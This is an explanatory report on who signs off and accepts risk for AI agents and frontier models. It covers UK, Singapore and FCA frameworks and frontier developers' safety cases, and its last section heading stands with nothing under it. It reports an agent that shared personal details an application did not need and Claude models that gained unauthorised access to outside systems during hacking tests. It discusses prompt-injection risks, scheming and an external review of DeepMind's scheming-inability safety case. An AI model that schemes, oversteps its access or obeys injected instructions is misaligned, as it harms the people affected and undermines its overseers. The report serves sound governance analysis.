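That evidence goes into an evidence pack, the operating model's closest equivalent to a safety case. The pack includes a one-page account of the service, a description of the AI model and its limits, and a tracker that lists each claim with its evidence and owner. It also has a card for each way the service could fail, much like a hazard log entry. A separate decision log records what happened at the end of each phase. The operating model sets a scale of 1 to 4 for the team's answers. An answer of "We have tested this" scores 1, while a score of 4 requires the test result, the control, the control's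 owner and a plan for revising it.

A tracker can have good evidence for every claim without an argument that the claims, taken together, show the service is safe. The owner of the carers' service should also ask for that argument, in one or two pages, so that the department's audit and risk committee can check it from outside the project. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that such committees ask whether the organisation is clear about why it is using AI and which risks it must manage.

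### What the thresholds permit

The operating model sets default thresholds for four measures.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on test tasks, at least | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Gap in accuracy between protected groups, at most | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Answers with unsupported claims, at most | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests, at least | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

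A service that misses one of these thresholds must pause. Each service also sets its own higher standard, and has to fix problems if its results fall between the threshold and that standard.

There are good reasons to publish numbers like these. The UK government says the most common failure in departments is not deploying AI at all, because nobody is sure what "good enough" means. A fixed threshold gives cautious officials a standard to rely on and makes it harder for enthusiastic ones to lower that standard after a disappointing test. But the operating model doesn't include the reasoning behind its numbers, and some of them permit a lot of errors.

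If the carers' agent is at R3, it may make unsupported claims in 2 per cent of its answers.

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 a year

At R4 the limit is 1,000. The accuracy threshold is looser still, allowing 8,000 wrong outputs a year at R3 and 5,000 at R4.

The thresholds also don't account for severity. An invented closing time for the department's office counts the same as an invented rule about backdating. If one in 20 of the 2,000 unsupported claims costs a carer £1,500, those 100 claims account for all 100 carers in the earlier example. The department should set a separate, stricter limit for answers that affect how much money someone receives.

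The refusal threshold is too low for some hazards. If 1,000 callers a year ask for somebody else's details, a refusal rate of 98 per cent lets 20 of them succeed, and one could be a violent former partner. As at the airline, software should withhold the record from the agent, so that protecting it does not depend on the agent refusing the request.

Even the limit on gaps between groups can allow a large difference in error rates. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time for most carers and 92 per cent of the time for disabled carers, it meets the R4 limit of 3 points, but disabled carers get wrong answers 60 per cent more often.

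### How many tests a threshold needs

Before the owner can rely on a threshold, the team has to show that the service meets it. Suppose the department wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of answers contain an unsupported claim. A service with a true failure rate of p will pass n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.99ⁿ when the failure rate is 1 per cent. The team needs enough trials to bring that probability down to 5 per cent.

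0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The smallest whole number that works is 299. A service with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass. The opticians' shortcut of 3/n comes from the same formula, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

If the agent fails even once, the 299 trials no longer show what the department wanted. The team needs 473 trials to allow for one failure and 628 to allow for two. It must choose the number before it starts, because a team that keeps adding trials until it passes will eventually approve some bad services. A small test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

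Comparing only the test score with the threshold would be a much weaker check. An agent that fails once in 100 trials has a measured failure rate of 1 per cent, but its true rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent. The operating model calls for a confidence interval only for accuracy at R4, and doesn't specify whether the whole interval has to clear the threshold. The department should require this for all four measures.

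Measuring a gap between groups takes even more tests. If the agent is right about 95 per cent of the time and the team tests 100 questions from each of two groups, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, twice the R4 limit. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 400 questions per group, and even then, the team can conclude that the gap is within the limit only if the measured gap is close to zero.

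These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewordings of one question, like the opticians' repeated runs, aren't fully independent, and questions written by officials may leave out the confusing details that carers include. Even if the agent made no unsupported claims on 299 well-chosen questions, it could still make nearly 1,000 a year.

### When the supplier changes the model

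The operating model sets out what happens when a supplier replaces the AI model after sign-off. At R1, the team tells the owner. At R2, it reruns its tests and checks for new bias. At R3, it pauses the affected process, revalidates it and updates the public record. At R4, the whole service halts until the team has revalidated it and the senior responsible owner has signed again. Under the R4 rule, the opticians' agent would have stopped on 9 March, when the supplier replaced the version they had tested.

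A halt can also cause harm. The carers' agent answers about 400 questions each working day. If each takes a person ten minutes, the department needs about eleven staff, each spending six hours a day on the phone, to cover a halt. If it dismissed those staff to pay for the agent, carers will get no answers during the halt, and the owner will be under pressure to sign quickly. The business case should include the cost of keeping enough trained people. The department can also try to avoid the halt by getting the new version from the supplier early and testing it while the old one still runs.

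The rule works only if the department knows about the change. The operating model bans silent updates, but the department still needs a way to detect them. Besides requiring notice in the contract, the department could run regular tests with known answers, like the airline's.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is specific to agents and focuses more on what they do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

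*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that the framework sorts risks by their bad outcomes, not into tiers like those in the EU's AI Act. The outcomes are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The latest version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists factors that make these outcomes worse or more likely. Impact rises if the agent can change data or take actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and the agent's exposure to outside systems. For example, the department can easily correct a wrong address in a carer's record, but it can't undo the disclosure if it has already posted a letter about the carer's finances to that address.

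A test described in the framework shows why actions need their own measures. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that operates a computer to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given. An application with unneeded details could still be accurate and fully supported, and so pass all four of the UK thresholds.

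One agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. The carers' department could also set tiers by type of action, instead of one tier for the whole agent. It should be careful about which actions it calls reversible, though. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but people may remember what they read after their access is withdrawn.

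The two frameworks also treat new permissions differently. The UK operating model lists five kinds of change that need review: settings, retraining, versions, suppliers and reference material. A new tool would fit only under settings. IMDA lists tool changes among the triggers for review, and suggests a full governance review when an agent gets more autonomy. IMDA's approach seems safer, since letting the carers' agent send letters could matter more than a new model version.

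IMDA sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't require a single named official to accept the residual risk. It leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable and suggests how leaders, product teams, security staff and users might share the work.

### Starting from what the agent can do

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a more detailed method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. It starts from capabilities, meaning the actions an agent can take by itself, rather than from tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives three reasons for this. Tools change too quickly for anyone to write rules for each one, a single tool can allow many different actions, and laypeople can understand "sends official letters" more easily than the name of a piece of software.

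GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* divides the work into four steps: list the capabilities, score their risks, choose controls, and assess the remaining risk. Its worked example is a fact checker whose six agents split a text into claims, search the web and an internal database for evidence, and judge whether each claim is true. The system has six capabilities, including web search and file management.

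The team scored 35 risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5, and kept the six that scored above 9. Four of those six involved prompt injection. Overwriting files scored 1, because the system can only read them. Malicious websites scored 20, because a web page could contain instructions that change the verdict. The controls included filtering web content, requiring more than one source for some claims, and helping users check answers against the original material.

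The cut-off keeps the list manageable but can remove rare, catastrophic risks. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, so the team drops it before considering any controls. The NHS matrix avoids this by scoring every catastrophic hazard at least 3. A department using ARC for the carers' agent should keep every maximum-impact risk on the list, however unlikely it seems.

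Scores also depend on the setting. Unqualified medical or legal advice scored 6 and dropped out, partly because the fact checker was for internal use. If GovTech opened it to the public, the team would have to rescore that risk. Capabilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. If the carers' agent can read letters and change bank details, a forged letter with hidden instructions could divert someone's benefit. The ARC paper warns that such combinations can leave residual risk even after the team adds controls for each capability.

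The fact checker's team identified three residual risks: more sophisticated prompt injection, early errors that spread through later steps, and poor judgement of sources. It considered the third highly likely, especially in technical subjects. The team planned to monitor the system for unusual activity, collect users' feedback, and start with small pilots checked by subject experts. The example doesn't include new scores or say who accepted the risks. GovTech provides no standard template for this step because the answer depends so much on the use. A department that adopts ARC could have its senior responsible owner name each residual risk in the decision log and record whether they accept or refuse it.

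## Financial firms: senior managers who answer personally

A senior manager at a British bank or insurer has more to lose than the senior responsible owner of a government service, because regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the industry for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. Parliament created this liability after the 2008 financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

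### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. They approve each senior manager individually. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the person answers for. Banks and larger insurers also keep a map of all these responsibilities, which should reveal any activity that no senior manager answers for.

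The certification rules cover less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the firm itself must certify each year that they are fit for the job. One certified role covers whoever approves the use of a trading algorithm or a major change to one, which is close to signing off an agent. No certified role is specific to approving a customer service agent.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can penalise a manager over an agent's harmful error only if it shows that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. A 2013 law would have made bank managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016.

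The regime also requires senior managers to delegate only to suitable people and to oversee the work. In a November 2026 speech, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, treated AI agents as a new case of the old problem of delegation. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall stressed governance and accountability but did not call for new regulation. The comparison with staff is useful but limited, because a manager can ask an employee to explain a decision and expect to work with the same person the next day, whereas a supplier may replace an agent's model overnight.

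In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes to reduce the regime's burden on firms. The Treasury wanted to halve it, partly by requiring approval for fewer senior posts and by taking the certification rules out of the Act so that regulators could simplify them. The regulators proposed giving firms up to six months to submit an updated statement of responsibilities. An agent's permissions can change several times in that period, so a firm would need its own up-to-date record of who answers for the agent. The proposals kept the test for penalising a manager.

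The FCA then commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which reported in July 2026. An early account by the law firm CMS, *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*, describes the review as questioning whether the senior managers regime suited chains of accountability between firms and model developers. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to remain unchanged, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

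### Foreseeable harm and the firm's own losses

The rule an agent is most likely to break is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it also requires them to act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm. Harm is foreseeable if the firm knew, or should have known at the time, that its product or conduct could cause it. The FCA doesn't apply hindsight, and a firm doesn't have to protect customers from a risk that is part of the product and that they reasonably understood and accepted, such as a fall in share prices. The law firm TLT points out in *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) that the duty applies equally to automated and human decisions.

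A hazard log makes it harder for a firm to claim that it didn't foresee a harm. This could tempt a cautious manager to leave out an awkward hazard, but the omission is a poor defence, because the duty also covers what the firm should have known.

A bank's risk register usually starts from a different kind of harm, the bank's own losses. International banking rules define operational risk as the risk of these losses arising from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Customers' losses enter the register only if the bank has to pay for them.

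Suppose an insurer's AI agent amends home insurance policies by chat. A customer writes that she is staying with her mother until spring while builders work on her home, and that her husband will be at the house most nights. The agent marks the house as unoccupied. The policy doesn't cover theft or burst pipes in an unoccupied house. In February a pipe bursts and does £18,000 of damage.

The agent makes 7,500 changes to occupancy a year and wrongly marks a house as empty in 2 per cent of them, or 150 households. If one in 50 of these has a theft or a burst pipe before anyone corrects the record, three households a year make claims totalling £54,000. The claims team refuses all three because the record lists the houses as empty. Two households give up. The third complains, and the insurer pays the £18,000 claim plus £500 for the distress.

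£54,000 owed − £18,500 paid = £35,500 saved

The agent's error has made the insurer money, so it wouldn't appear in a register that counts only the firm's losses. The firm could add the cost of a possible fine, but it would be fined only if the FCA found out. The customers' £36,000 needs its own entry, with a severity rating that reflects what happens to a family that can't pay for the repairs.

### The FCA's October 2026 publication

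On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms, contact with the industry and testing programmes. Firms had complained that they couldn't tell how existing rules applied to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The publication covers AI that firms build, buy, find embedded in other software or give to staff to support decisions, and it adds no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples, which include 20 short case studies, are illustrative and that the FCA intends to update them.

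Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, and to set up accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deploying the agents. An inventory is most useful for sign-off if each entry names the agent's owner, the systems it can read and change, its controls, and the person who can switch it off. The home insurer's entry should state that the agent can remove cover, because readers could miss this if the entry said only "processes policy amendments".

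Such lists are overdue. The Legal 500 reports that in a survey the Bank of England and FCA published a week later, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2 per cent of the firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Controls on data risk before deployment were more common than continued monitoring afterwards. The firms that replied may be keener on AI than the rest.

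The FCA found firms that had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also lacked a formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, so they had little documentation to show an auditor.

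The FCA's guidance on human oversight is the most useful part for anyone writing a hazard log. The FCA warns that manual review can become a box-ticking exercise and can give a firm false comfort while the underlying problem remains. It wants firms to define in advance what should trigger escalation to a person. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm that depends on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses the model.

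At the home insurer, a reviewer who has to approve 60 amendments an hour will see a valid form and press "approve". A meaningful reviewer check requires the customer's message beside the proposed change, time to read both, and the authority to refuse. If reviewers correct the same mistake about occupancy every week, the insurer should remove the agent's permission to make that change until someone has fixed the cause.

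The FCA expects senior managers to understand the AI in their own area well enough to oversee it and challenge the people who run it, though they don't have to be technical specialists. The regulator also considers it good practice for them to own the risk from the design stage. Managers still have to guess how much testing is enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle complains in an opinion article (Rundle, 2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects.

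On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It expects firms to show that they understand an agent's autonomy and risks, and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a third party supplies the agent. The FCA also plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, so firms will need to be able to detect near misses.

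### A valid amendment with the wrong result

The agent that marked the house as unoccupied stayed within its permissions. It changed the right customer's policy, used a permitted value and sent a confirmation. An access log would show nothing unusual, and several people could have looked at the case without noticing the mistake.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | A new policy document, with "unoccupied" on page 3 | Nothing directly; she can report the mistake if she notices it |
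| Quality reviewers | The message and the change, if the case is in their sample | Nothing; they can alert the head of operations |
| The supplier | The conversation, but not the later claim | The agent, for every insurer that uses it |
| The claims handler | The record, and the conversation if they look for it | The refusal of this one claim |
| The chief operations officer | A monthly error rate | The agent's permission to change policies |

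The reviewers have the best chance of finding the error early, but only if they concentrate on occupancy changes. They read a random 200 of the agent's 20,000 amendments each month, so they should come across a wrong occupancy change about once every eight months. If they instead read 200 of the 625 monthly occupancy changes, they should find about four wrong ones a month. The insurer could also have claims handlers read the original conversation before refusing any claim because of a change the agent made.

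The chief operations officer approved the launch using a paper that rated "incorrect amendment" as a low risk, because correcting one costs £9 in staff time. The paper didn't mention that an amendment could remove cover. The officer is accountable for the agent, but nobody accepted the risk that left the family with an £18,000 repair bill, because nobody had described it. The chief underwriting officer, who answers for the policy terms, knew that unoccupied houses lose cover, but nobody had told them that an agent could mark houses as unoccupied.

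A better entry would need the chief underwriting officer to confirm what each change does to a customer's cover, and the chief operations officer, who can suspend the agent, to accept the residual risk. The main control could be software that holds any change reducing cover until the customer answers a plain question, such as "Will anyone be sleeping at the house?" If that cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the insurer should expect one wrongly refused household about every seven years. The chief operations officer's statement of responsibilities should also make clear that they answer for the agent.

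If the FCA investigated the original launch, it would first have to show that the insurer broke a rule. One misread message probably wouldn't prove a breach of the Consumer Duty, but 150 a year might, because anyone who read the policy could foresee the loss of cover. The outcome for the officer would then depend on what they had done. An officer who had asked which amendments could harm customers, seen those conversations tested and acted on the results would have a good defence even if the agent made a mistake. The defence would be much weaker if a claims handler had reported the fault in October and the agent was still making the change in February.

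### Whether personal liability helps

The argument for personal liability is that it gives someone a reason to ask awkward questions before launch, but that person must also have the authority to act on the answers. An NHS clinical safety officer can lose their professional registration, but the financial regime puts the personal risk on the executive who makes the decision.

There is some evidence that the regime changes behaviour. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' conduct. However, the firms were reporting to their own regulator, and an executive who behaves better may still miss a fault in a policy system.

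Penalties have been rare. The two regulators imposed the first in 2018, fining Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case concerned Staley's own conduct, so it offers little guidance on supervising a system.

The case of Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, is much closer to one involving an AI agent. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, run by a supplier in its parent company's group. The platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million.

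Many firms may rely on suppliers in a similar way. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party AI systems. A manager who wants to show that they took reasonable steps should also test the agent on the firm's own policies and customers.

Abarca was fined five years after the failure. AI agents change every few months, so lessons from a penalty that slow would arrive late. Having a named responsibility and a career to lose probably deters managers more than the penalties themselves do.

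That deterrent can also produce defensive paperwork. A worried manager may commission legal opinions and collect ten signatures without anyone testing the conversation about the builders. The manager may also refuse a useful agent, which could leave customers waiting 40 minutes on the phone to report a burst pipe. That delay harms customers too, but a regulator is less likely to pursue the manager for it. The Treasury wants to halve the regime's burden, which suggests that ministers think it creates too much paperwork, although the proposals mostly concerned approvals and filings.

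Another objection is that managers take the blame for models they can't control. The banks' trade body UK Finance (2025) says the existing principles are unclear on liability and human oversight for agents. In the lobby group TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, members asked how the regime applies when a supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. The chief operations officer at the home insurer can't inspect how the developer trained the model, and a small broker has little chance of negotiating the notice of model changes that the FCA recommends.

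But these managers control what the agent may do. A broker whose supplier won't give notice of changes can let the agent update phone numbers but block it from making any change that reduces cover. It seems fair to hold a manager responsible for that choice, but not to penalise them for a fault that neither the supplier's disclosures nor sensible testing could have revealed. The reasonable steps test should protect them in that case. How far it protects them will remain uncertain until a regulator brings a case about an AI agent, and there is apparently no public one yet.

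## AI developers: safety cases for frontier models

Before the home insurer could buy its agent, the developer of the underlying model had to decide to train the model, let its own staff use it and release it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, make these decisions mainly with catastrophes in mind, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, or a model acting against its developer's wishes on a large scale. The deployer remains responsible for ordinary errors such as wrong refunds and missed appointments.

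Developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a likelihood, whereas an airline can count its wrong refunds. Their frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could make a catastrophe substantially more likely. If a model is below the threshold, the developer accepts the risk because it believes the model can't do the harm. Once a model is above it, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

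### Who decides at each company

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually clear about who accepts the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

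OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across the company (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Paul Christiano, who sits on that committee, argues in a personal capacity that developers should probably slow down now, so at least one of the people overseeing OpenAI's decisions seems to think the industry is accepting too much risk.

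In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review matters because a model can do damage inside the company, where it may have access to code and computing power that no customer would get. Each review needs a named person who can refuse approval. Otherwise, hundreds of employees may already rely on the model by the time it reaches the release review.

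Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi describes its main elements as a safety roadmap, a risk report every three to six months, and points at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) can veto a big advance in capabilities. Having several vetoes makes it easier to stop a model, but a veto isn't a sign-off. If a model causes harm, each of the four could say it had relied on the other three.

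The commentator's main objection is that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, which makes it a plan rather than a set of commitments. Nathan Calvin complains that the third version abandons a promise to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. He pointed out that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. This is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a model even at some disadvantage to itself, but weaker evidence of what it would do under a different chief executive or with a competitor further ahead, which is when a fixed rule would matter most.

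Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automating AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). If a model reaches a misuse level, DeepMind needs a safety case before general release, and a corporate governance body has to find that case adequate. The framework doesn't name an individual who accepts the risk, an omission that would leave a gap in a British bank's map of responsibilities.

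### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for more detail from developers about the criteria and the people. Developers can choose to sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed.

Under the code's commitment on risk acceptance, a developer must define measurable risk tiers before it assesses the model, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for possible improvements to the model after release. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release.

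The commitment on responsibility divides the work into four functions. Somebody has to own each risk and manage the response to it. Others support and monitor that work, a board committee or similar body oversees it, and an internal auditor or outside assessor checks whether the arrangement works. The code suggests posts such as a chief risk officer, but the developer can choose. This divides the work more fully than DCB0160 requires of a hospital, where the clinical safety officer often has to both run and oversee the process.

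The code still lets developers write their own risk tiers. NHS trusts also set their own risk criteria, but lax criteria there mostly endanger the trust's own patients, whereas a frontier model may endanger people in countries where the developer has no customers. The EU's regulator can question the tiers, but a developer that has set them badly may not find out until a model is already in use.

### The review of a DeepMind safety case

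*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough outside reviews of a frontier safety case. DeepMind researchers had published the case in 2025 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic, drew a model of the system, worked out how harm could happen, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, or arguments that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe enough to deploy.

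The safety case uses three propositions about the model: H, that it can cause severe harm; S, that it is as good as the best humans at acting without being noticed; and A, that it understands its own situation well enough to plan around it.

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

Therefore, not H

The argument is valid, so it can only be challenged on its premises. Barrett and colleagues dispute the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it.

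CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight, whose loss falls well short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term in the safety case, so the reviewers set the threshold at about $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument concerns a model that means to do harm. But the published claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" makes no exception for mistakes.

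For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests. The reviewers judged that these gave moderate support to the claim that the model couldn't reliably do the tested tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also doubt that behavioural tests alone can ever be enough for such a high-stakes decision. The arithmetic used for the carers' agent supports their doubt. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model does something catastrophic in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure. If its staff then gave the model ten million tasks a year, the tests would still be consistent with almost ten catastrophes a year.

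The review also compares the published case with the records that engineers in other industries would expect to find behind it.

| Record | What DeepMind published | What the reviewers found missing |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | The models tested and the test environments | The boundary of the deployed system, including its tools, permissions and human overseers |
| Hazard log | Three threat models, described in prose | Traceable entries with causes, consequences and severity ratings; an argument that the list is complete |
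| Risk target | None | A maximum tolerable probability of harm |
| Test plan | Detailed accounts of the tests | A link from each test to a safety requirement, with a level of statistical confidence |
| Residual-risk summary | A list of doubts about the argument | The size of the risk that remains, and why it is acceptable |
| Monitoring that feeds back | A statement that the case also covers "immediate successors" within four months | Measurable conditions for reopening the case; a route for incidents and near misses into the hazard log |

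The missing system definition probably matters most. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean its own research staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A model that drafts code for a research team has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that helps maintain Android. Without knowing which deployment they were assessing, the reviewers couldn't judge how much evidence would be enough.

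The four-month period has a weakness peculiar to AI. The safety case depends on DeepMind's models being bad at understanding their situation and at planning, but DeepMind is working to improve both abilities because customers want them. An aircraft manufacturer, by comparison, doesn't try to change how the wings behave in the months after certification.

Some of the criticism may be unfair. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind may also hold some of the missing records privately. Barrett and colleagues praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and regard the gaps as typical of the field. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it has apparently not published a reply.

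The reviewers recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case that supports a deployment decision. This is meant to let critics attack the argument without attacking a colleague. A named person should still accept the risk, so that others know whom to ask why the doubts on DeepMind's list were acceptable.

### Building on established safety engineering

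An argument published a month before the review makes DeepMind's gaps look less like an oversight. Feakins and colleagues contend that AI developers borrowed the name and reputation of the safety case but left out most of the engineering behind it. Developers cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation to justify using them, but that record is a reason to use them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods that produced it.

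The biggest difference is in timing. An airliner is safe to fly because its designers made thousands of decisions to reduce the chance of a crash, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers usually start a safety case when the model is finished, and base it on testers having found nothing wrong. They would start before training. A developer worried about biological weapons could change the training data and record why. Managers would consider the risks of a new design before anyone built it, and keep revising the safety case until they retired the model.

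They also find faults in how the arguments are constructed. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with test results. It leaves out the reasoning that should connect the two, such as why a system that fails those tests would also fail against a real target. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that led British regulators to adopt safety cases.

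Early design decisions can't support as much of the safety argument for an AI model as they do for an aircraft. An engineer can explain from physics why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, and can calculate by how much. A developer who removes documents about viruses from the training data has to test the finished model to learn what difference that made. Early decisions are still worth recording, because the record shows which precautions the developer considered and rejected.

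Some AI safety researchers make much the same objection as the critics of "paper safety" and want developers to collect evidence about the risk instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting such evidence. Their answer works if the hazard analysis comes first.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one established method for that analysis. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for systems in which accidents come from bad interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. For each action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could result if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late,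 or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that a developer uses internally. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced some of them back to possible causes. The analysis found causes that a less structured one could miss, each with a traceable path from the loss to the control that should prevent it. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests, and expects language models to do a growing share of the work. The trial showed that STPA can lengthen and organise a list of hazards, but because the system was hypothetical, it did not show that a developer using STPA would have fewer accidents.

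Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. STPA is good at finding this kind of cause. An analyst would draw an arrow for the feedback that shows the testers whether the test machine is connected to the internet. If no such feedback exists, the analyst has found a hazard without needing to know anything about the model.

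### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

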